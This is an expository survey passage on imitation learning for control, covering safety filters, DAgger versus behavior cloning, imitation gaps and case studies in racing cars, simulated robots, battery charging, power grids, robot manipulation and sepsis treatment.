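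A filter can also make the training data unrepresentative of later use. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the machine and its filter together behave like a new, safe machine, on which any learning method can practice. DAgger's guarantee applies to the learner's performance on this combined machine. If the developer removes the filter after training, the policy may reach states missing from its training data because the filter prevented them.

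Experiments with people show a similar dependence. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) asked 20 people to fly a simulated lunar lander, with and without an automatic override that had no information about their goal. The override blocked unhelpful commands and took control close to obstacles. Participants completed 96.0 percent of their flights safely with it and 38.5 percent without it. In the simplest environment, successful flights with the override took an average of 27.0 seconds, compared with 15.5 without it, and ended at about a third of the speed.

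Broad and colleagues then trained a network by behavior cloning on the assisted flights. In the environment with a narrow passage, the network failed to avoid the obstacles when flying alone but got through safely with the override on. They suggest keeping the override so that the network stays close to the states in its training data. A developer who plans to remove a filter should therefore first test the policy without it in a simulator, or loosen the limits gradually on a machine that can tolerate small violations.

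### Training a policy to need fewer corrections

Another approach uses the filter's corrections to train the policy. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, alternate between an imitation step, which moves the network's actions toward the expert's, and several safety steps, which move each unsafe action toward the nearest one that the filter would accept. The finished network runs without a filter.

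The more common alternative adds a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss. Suppose the expert's action is 1 but the safe limit is 0.5. With squared losses and a penalty weight of λ, the action that minimizes the total loss exceeds the limit by 0.5/(1 + λ), so every finite weight leaves some violation. Now suppose training alternates between imitation steps, which move the action a tenth of the way to the expert's, and safety steps, which halve its excess over the limit. The action settles 0.045 above the limit with one safety step per imitation step, 0.0016 above with five, and 0.0002 above with eight.

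Cao and Borrelli tested the method in a simulated race, using DAgger to collect the data. They counted an episode as a violation if the car left the track limits or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

| Controller | Violating episodes | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert with a filter while driving | None | 5.219 s |
| Network copying the expert | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
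| Network copying the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
| Network with a penalty, at its best weight | 21 of 360 (6%) | 5.136 s |
| Network with alternating safety steps | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

The network that copied the filtered expert still left the limits in 7 percent of episodes, so copying safe actions was not enough to make it safe. The alternating method reduced this to 1 percent and was as fast as ordinary imitation. All seven violations came from two of the six training runs.

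The theory behind the method doesn't explain this result. It shows that the network's actions on the training states become safe if each safety step moves them consistently toward the safe set. In the race, only 6 to 7.5 percent of the states used in the safety steps needed a correction. Because all the network's actions depend on the same parameters, correcting those actions changed others too, and 88 to 95 percent of the total squared change was to actions in states that needed no correction.

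Cao and Borrelli found that the benefit came through the data. They trained new networks, by imitation alone, on the final dataset from each run of a version with seven safety steps. These networks violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for networks trained on the datasets from ordinary runs. The safety steps had changed how the learner drove early in training and therefore which states it visited, and the expert's labels for those states taught safer driving.

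This method doesn't make training safe. For roughly the first 90 of 300 passes through the data, nearly every test episode ended in a violation, whichever method Cao and Borrelli used. On a real car, those early policies would still need a filter or have to practice in a simulator. Cao and Borrelli call a filter a sensible fallback even for the finished network, because their theory covers only the training states.

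### What a filter needs

A safety filter needs information about where the danger is. Tearle and colleagues had a motion-capture system and a map of the track. Jung and colleagues assume that the filter receives the true positions of the robot and all relevant objects, and that obstacles don't move. A car that relies on a camera can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

A network can learn to filter actions from camera images alone. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), a camera-based filter learns to copy the corrections of a teacher filter that has access to exact information in a simulator. The training data include rollouts with the filter on and rollouts with it off, because the robot visits different states in each. But the camera-based filter is also trained by imitation, so it can make mistakes on unfamiliar images.

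The filter also has to finish its calculation before the machine is in danger. Jung and colleagues needed 0.42 seconds to compute each plan for a real robot arm moving a bottle among wine glasses. A car at 20 meters per second travels more than 8 meters in that time. A filter can often be faster than the expert because it only has to keep the machine safe, not do the task well. But it still needs a model simple enough to solve and accurate enough to trust.

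Such models are hard to get for soft objects. A robot that folds cloth or moves living tissue would need to predict how the material bends, stretches and tears, and a camera shows only its surface. Sometimes a simpler limit is enough. In one real-world task, Römer and colleagues had a robot arm put a fork into a person's mouth. Their filter keeps the arm's kinetic energy below thresholds for pain and injury, which doesn't require a model of the mouth. This protects against a hard impact, but a similar limit on a surgical robot wouldn't prevent a slow cut in the wrong place.

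Medical treatment can lack everything a safety filter requires. A controller that doses a drug would need a model of how the particular patient responds, and it may be unable to measure the harm it has to avoid until that harm has happened. It may also have no safe fallback, because a dose already given keeps acting and withholding the next one can be dangerous too.

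## How close does an imitator come to its expert?

On simple simulated tasks, an imitator can perform almost as well as its expert. On harder tasks a gap usually remains, and it tends to be smaller after interactive training than after behavior cloning. Average scores can make the gap look smaller than it is, because most experiments include too few runs to measure rare failures. An imitator can surpass its expert, but this usually requires a training signal other than agreement with the expert.

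### Why the expert sets the standard

The loss in imitation learning measures how far the learner's action is from the expert's and has no term for staying on the road. In the dirt-track experiments, Pan and colleagues gave the cost function to the predictive controller but not to the network that copied the controller. If an expert brakes too late for a bend, a learner that brakes equally late has zero loss, while one that brakes earlier has a positive loss.

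The usual aim is therefore to match the expert, which means reducing the imitation gap to zero. Pan and colleagues use an identity from earlier work that shows how this gap depends on individual actions. For a deterministic expert,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = average over the learner's rollouts of Σₜ [Q*(xₜ, π*(xₜ)) − Q*(xₜ, aₜ)],

where Q*(x, a) is, as before, the expected future reward if the expert takes over after action a. Each term is the price of one learner action.

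A term is negative when the learner's action is better than the expert's. Suppose a learner's action differs from its expert's in 20 of 600 decisions. Fifteen of these differences have no effect on the score, four lose a point each and one gains two points. The gap is only 2 points, but an error count includes all 20 differences, even the one that gained points.

### How equal averages can hide more failures

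A learner can have an imitation gap of zero and still fail more often than the expert. Suppose the expert scores 590 points in every one-minute drive. The learner drives a little more smoothly and scores 596 in 99 drives out of 100, but in the other it leaves the road at once and scores nothing. Both average about 590 points, even though the learner leaves the road in 1 percent of drives and the expert never does.

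A short test would probably miss this, because the learner has an 82 percent chance of completing 20 drives without a crash. It takes about 300 drives without a crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the crash rate is below 1 percent. The robot and control experiments below used between 3 and 100 test runs per policy.

### The dirt-track car

Pan and colleagues tested their car on an oval track about 3 meters wide and 30 meters long, lined with soft plastic tubes. Each test run lasted up to one minute, or 3,000 decisions. The first cloned policy learned from 3,000 samples of the expert's driving and was the starting point for DAgger. Three DAgger rounds then added one rollout each. The probability that the expert acted was 60 percent in the first round, 36 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third. For comparison, they trained further clones on equal amounts of expert data.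 The figures are averages over three test runs.

| Policy | Training samples | Average speed | Share of the minute completed | Steering disagreement with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | None | 6.05 m/s | 100% | 0 |
| Clone | 3,000 | 4.97 m/s | 100% | 0.092 |
| Clone | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 51% | 0.162 |
| Clone | 9,000 | 5.79 m/s | 53% | 0.193 |
| Clone | 12,000 | 5.95 m/s | 69% | 0.125 |
| DAgger, round 1 | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 0.112 |
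| DAgger, round 2 | 9,000 | 5.89 m/s | 100% | 0.095 |
| DAgger, round 3 | 12,000 | 6.07 m/s | 100% | 0.073 |

The clone with 6,000 samples drove at almost exactly the expert's speed but lasted only about half a minute, so average speed alone can be misleading. The completion figures imply that at least five of the nine test runs by the three faster clones ended early, while all nine DAgger runs lasted the full minute.

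More demonstrations did not make the clone safer at first. The clone with the least data copied the throttle poorly and drove slowly, which made the track easier. The later clones copied the throttle better but steered worse, so they drove faster and crashed more.

The final DAgger policy matched the expert in speed and completion, but with only three test runs, its true crash rate could still be as high as 63 percent at 95 percent confidence. The DAgger policies improved in every round, unlike the forest drone's. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis and attribute the improvement to the expert continuing to do part of the driving, but one sequence of three rounds is weak support for that explanation.

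The safety module also affected the training data. To protect the car, the experimenters took over by remote control or pressed a stop button when a rollout was about to end in a crash, and they left that rollout out of the data. This discarded examples from just before a crash, which could have been especially useful for learning to recover. The paper doesn't report how many rollouts they interrupted, so the number of near-crashes during the three successful DAgger rounds is unknown.

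For this car, interactive training was worth the risk of letting a partly trained policy drive. The recorded rollouts were about three minutes of shared driving by a 22-kilogram car between soft barriers, with someone ready to stop it. With cloning, the learner didn't drive during training, but the cloned policies crashed when tested on the same track. The result doesn't justify using the same procedure on a full-size car, for which the equivalent speed would be 108 kilometers per hour by the paper's scaling.

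### Simulated robots that run, hop and walk

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) compared imitators with experts on three simulated robots. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each clone learned from three demonstrations of 1,000 decisions each.

The scores count later rewards less than earlier ones. A reward after t steps has weight γᵗ, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. These are the scores for an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, with the percentage of the expert's score in parentheses:

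| Robot | Expert | Clone | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,097 | 537 (13%) | 3,731 (91%) |
| Hopper | 2,223 | 408 (18%) | 1,903 (86%) |
| Walker2d | 3,152 | 995 (32%) | 2,964 (94%) |

With an effective horizon of only 10 steps, the clones scored 99 percent of the expert's total on Hopper and 105 percent on Walker2d. A clone can therefore start as well as its expert and still do badly over the whole run. But Foster and colleagues found that the scaled gap hardly changed with the horizon in Walker2d. The two results are compatible because three demonstrations are far too few for the newer cloning theorem to give a useful guarantee.

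Some of DAgger's advantage in this comparison may come from having more data. It started from the same three demonstrations, but collected another 1,000 states with expert labels every 5,000 training steps. Over 100,000 steps, this adds about 20,000 labels to the original 3,000, giving DAgger almost eight times as many. Xu and colleagues also observed that cloning becomes competitive when it has many demonstrations.

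Another method in the study, generative adversarial imitation learning, used no labels beyond the three demonstrations. It trains a second network to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. The learner earns a higher reward for pairs that this network classifies as the expert's. At the longest horizon, this method scored 81 percent of the expert's total on HalfCheetah, 98 percent on Hopper and 92 percent on Walker2d.

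The alternative to DAgger saved labels by running the learner for 3 million decisions. At ten decisions per second, that would take 83 hours on a real robot, compared with 33 minutes for DAgger's 20,000 decisions. In a simulator, the difference only adds computing time. On a machine that can fall and break, collecting DAgger's extra labels would probably be better than running the learner for so much longer.

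### Small policies that copy large ones

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, gave DAgger no more data than behavior cloning. Their procedure divides a fixed number of samples among the training rounds, and with a single round it becomes behavior cloning. They wanted policies that a person could read, so they trained linear rules, decision trees and small neural networks to imitate larger expert networks.

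These results come from about 40,000 imitators, all trained in simulation. Roughly 35,000 learned classic control problems, such as getting an underpowered car up a hill, 5,000 controlled simulated robots, and 400 played Atari games. On the classic problems, the imitators almost always matched their experts. On the robot tasks and Atari games, they fell short on average, even with the best training method. DAgger did better than behavior cloning on the classic problems and the robot tasks.

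The best method for the Atari games was a variant called Q-DAgger, which gives each state x the weight

w(x) = V*(x) − minₐ Q*(x, a),

where V*(x) is the expert's expected future reward from that state. The weight is large where the worst available action would be costly and near zero where every action is about equally good. This directs a small policy's limited capacity to the decisions that matter most. The same idea could help with safety, but only if the expert's value estimates reflect the harm that the developer wants to prevent.

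These averages include very small policies, so they don't show that a larger network would also fall short. A simpler policy isn't always worse, either. Trees tended to beat small neural networks on the Atari games, while small networks did best on the classic problems. A developer who needs a small policy may gain more from trying several types than from collecting more labels for one that can't represent the expert. The developer can compare them safely by running DAgger in a simulator.

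### Batteries and power grids

A fast battery charger has to stay below limits on voltage and temperature, which depend partly on conditions inside the cell that it can't measure. *Deep-MPC* (Espin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used DAgger to train a network to replace a predictive controller for this task. The expert knew the exact internal state and properties of each simulated battery, while the learner received a short history of noisy measurements, such as voltage, temperature and current.

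In 100 simulated tests with different batteries, the learner's current differed from the expert's by an average of −0.03 amperes, with a standard deviation of 2.66 amperes. The allowed range was −10 to 10 amperes. The average was near zero mainly because overcharging and undercharging errors canceled out. If the errors follow a bell curve, as the paper's plot suggests, about one in three was larger than 2.66 amperes.

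Such errors can matter because voltage responds to current immediately. In the paper's example battery, an extra 2.66 amperes raises the voltage by about 0.04 volts through one internal resistance alone. If the expert is already charging near the 4.2-volt limit, that increase can push the battery over the limit. Espin and colleagues report that the learner met the constraints "in most instances" but do not claim that it always will. They give no scores for a cloned policy, so their results don't show how much the interaction helped.

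Training took place only in simulation. It would take about 35 days of charging to repeat on one real battery, since each of the 15 DAgger rounds had 100 charging episodes of more than half an hour. Without a separate cutoff for voltage and temperature, running a partly trained policy on a real battery for that long would be hard to justify, because nobody measured the benefit.

A learner can also copy a more cautious expert. Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*, study systems with known linear dynamics and limits on their states and actions. Their expert is a *robust* predictive controller, which plans to stay within the limits despite small disturbances, so small errors by the learner need not violate them. The learner trains a controller for each time step in order. To train the controller for step 20, for example, it runs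 its controllers for the earlier steps, and the expert labels the resulting states.

Ahn and colleagues prove that with enough data the finished controller keeps the system stable and within its limits. They also report that it outperformed behavior cloning in simulations. The setting is unusually favorable to the proof because a common type of neural network can represent this kind of expert exactly. The proof does not cover every controller that runs during training.

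Running a partly trained controller on a national power grid would be much harder to defend. When an operator disconnects a line, its power shifts to other lines and can overload them, which may cause further disconnections. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE that advances in five-minute steps. Researchers can train a policy in it without exposing anyone to a blackout, although the policy can still fail on the real grid if the simulator omits something important.

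### A robot that learns while it works

Newer robot systems begin interactive training from large pretrained networks. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a real two-armed robot that inserted a screwdriver bit, folded a towel, hung up a towel and packed a chain into a box. A person watched and took over when necessary. Their system, TIDE, updated the policy while the robot worked and installed new versions between episodes.

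One experiment compared TIDE with the starting policy, a policy trained on additional offline demonstrations, and a version that collected the same kind of interactive data but updated the policy only at the end. Each final policy attempted each task 20 times without help. Both interactive methods made more progress than the starting policy and the policy trained on extra offline demonstrations on all four tasks. There was no human score for comparison, so the experiment measures the gain from interaction but not the remaining gap to the expert.

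In the screwdriver task, the person controlled the robot for about 48 seconds of the 21.6 minutes of movement in the training data. TIDE also learned from the robot's own actions in successful episodes. It labeled each sequence of 50 actions as human or robot, and during testing it used the human label to make the policy produce that kind of action. The final policy completed 80 percent of the task's steps, compared with 67.5 percent when the new training data contained only human actions and 65 percent without the labels.

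Updating the policy during collection added little to its final performance. TIDE completed the same number of screwdriver attempts as the version that waited until collection ended to update, one more on each towel task and two more on the chain task. These differences are small enough to be chance. A developer could therefore collect corrections with one tested policy and get most of the benefit without running a series of untested ones.

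For light objects and a supervised robot, the improvement probably justifies the risk. But Gu and colleagues kept only successful episodes and don't report how many they discarded, so the 48 seconds of human control don't show how often the robot got into trouble.

### What keeps an imitator below its expert

More labels can't make up for information that the expert has and the imitator lacks. Suppose a car's camera gives the same image at 5 and 8 meters per second, and the expert accelerates at the lower speed but brakes at the higher one. A network that receives only the image has to output the same command in both cases. If it is trained with squared loss, it averages the expert's two commands and may neither accelerate nor brake.

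Pan and colleagues found that a network without wheel-speed readings copied the expert less accurately at every amount of training data. A cheap sensor can therefore help more than additional driving by a partly trained policy. The battery network similarly used its history of measurements, since a battery's response to past current gives clues about its internal condition.

Changes in the machine can also widen the gap, because a predictive controller can use an updated model while a trained network keeps the response it learned. In the tests with the flexible robot arm, softer material made the learned policies perform worse when no filter protected them, but the expert remained accurate. Espin and colleagues trained their network on batteries with different capacities and resistances to prepare it for variation, but this helps only with changes that resemble those in the training set.

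Inconsistent labels from human experts can also widen the gap between imitator and expert, which is partly why Pan and colleagues chose an algorithmic expert. If the labeling interface is poor or the human reacts late, interactive training may put the machine at risk and still collect wrong labels.

### How an imitator can surpass its expert

Averaging is the simplest way for an imitator to outperform a human expert. Suppose a driver's steering varies randomly around the right angle with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A network that averages 100 independent examples of the same situation will typically be within 0.2 degrees of the right angle, so it can steer more steadily than the driver it learned from.

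Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, such as the drone pilot's exaggerated turns, and it fails when there are two good ways around an obstacle.

Rankings can show a learner which direction to improve in. Suppose three recorded laps took 60, 50 and 40 seconds, and someone ranks the faster laps higher. A computer could infer a reward for speed, and reinforcement learning could then find a 35-second lap that nobody demonstrated. But if none of the recordings show a car going too fast for a bend, the inferred reward may keep rising with speed until the car slides off the track. Rankings therefore need to include dangerous as well as slow behavior.

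Reinforcement learning from actual results also lets the learner surpass the expert, because a better action can earn a higher reward. But to find such actions, the learner has to try some that the expert wouldn't take. Pan and colleagues rejected ordinary trial-and-error learning for their car because it needed too much driving and could permanently damage the vehicle.

Recent robot systems try to limit this drawback by starting from demonstrations. The company Physical Intelligence did this in 2025 with π\*0.6, a robot model trained with a method called RECAP. According to Gu and colleagues, RECAP combines demonstrations, the robot's own rollouts and human corrections. It conditions the policy on each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action's expected result is than the policy's usual result from that state. Training can therefore favor a successful robot action over a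 less successful human one.

RECAP updates the policy in separate offline phases, so the developer can test each version before it controls the robot. However, estimating the advantage is difficult. If the only feedback is success or failure at the end of a long task, a bad estimate can reward an action that came before a success but didn't contribute to it.

### Copying doctors who make mistakes

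In medicine, a developer might want a policy to surpass the expert it learns from. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) used hospital records from 12,305 sepsis patients to compare policies that copy doctors with policies that try to improve on them.

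The method first identifies doubtful decisions. After each treatment, it counts how many of three warning signs appeared: worsening organ function, rising lactate in the blood, and falling blood pressure. The last two qualify only past set levels. The method marks a decision as poor if the count is higher than the average for similar patients. It then trains a good policy that avoids the marked decisions, a bad policy that copies them, and a middle policy from an equal mixture of the two.

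Next, a network learns a reward that puts these policies in the right order. For two treatment sequences, its main loss is

−log σ(C(better) − C(worse)),

where C adds up the rewards over a sequence and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two totals are equal and 0.05 when the better sequence leads by 3. Reinforcement learning then uses the recorded treatments to find a policy with a high total reward.

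| Policy | Estimated mortality | Effective number of decisions behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21.36% | 37,915 |
| Imitation with added exploration (POfD) | 18.63% | 91 |
| Imitation that favors better-rated decisions (IC-GAIL) | 18.25% | 251 |
| Reinforcement learning with a hand-designed reward (D3QN) | 14.76% | 1,266 |
| Reward learned from ranked policies (Smart Imitator) | 11.87% | 860 |

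If these estimates were right, about 64 more patients per 1,000 would die under the better of the two imitation methods than under Smart Imitator. Neither method is plain behavior cloning, so the study doesn't directly measure what an exact copy of the doctors would do.

The estimates are also much less certain than the percentages suggest. None of these policies was used to treat patients. Perera and colleagues used the recorded decisions that agreed with each policy to estimate its score, then used the relationship between scores and deaths in the records to estimate mortality. Patients with higher scores may have survived partly because they were already less ill. For Smart Imitator, the evidence was equivalent to only about 2 percent of the doctors' decisions.

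Interactive imitation would not solve the main problem here. Letting a partly trained policy treat patients would expose them to its mistakes, and the doctors' labels would still contain the doctors' own errors. A safer next step would be to record the policy's choices without acting on them while doctors treat the patients, then have specialists review the disagreements. However, this wouldn't show whether the policy's choices would have worked better than the doctors'.
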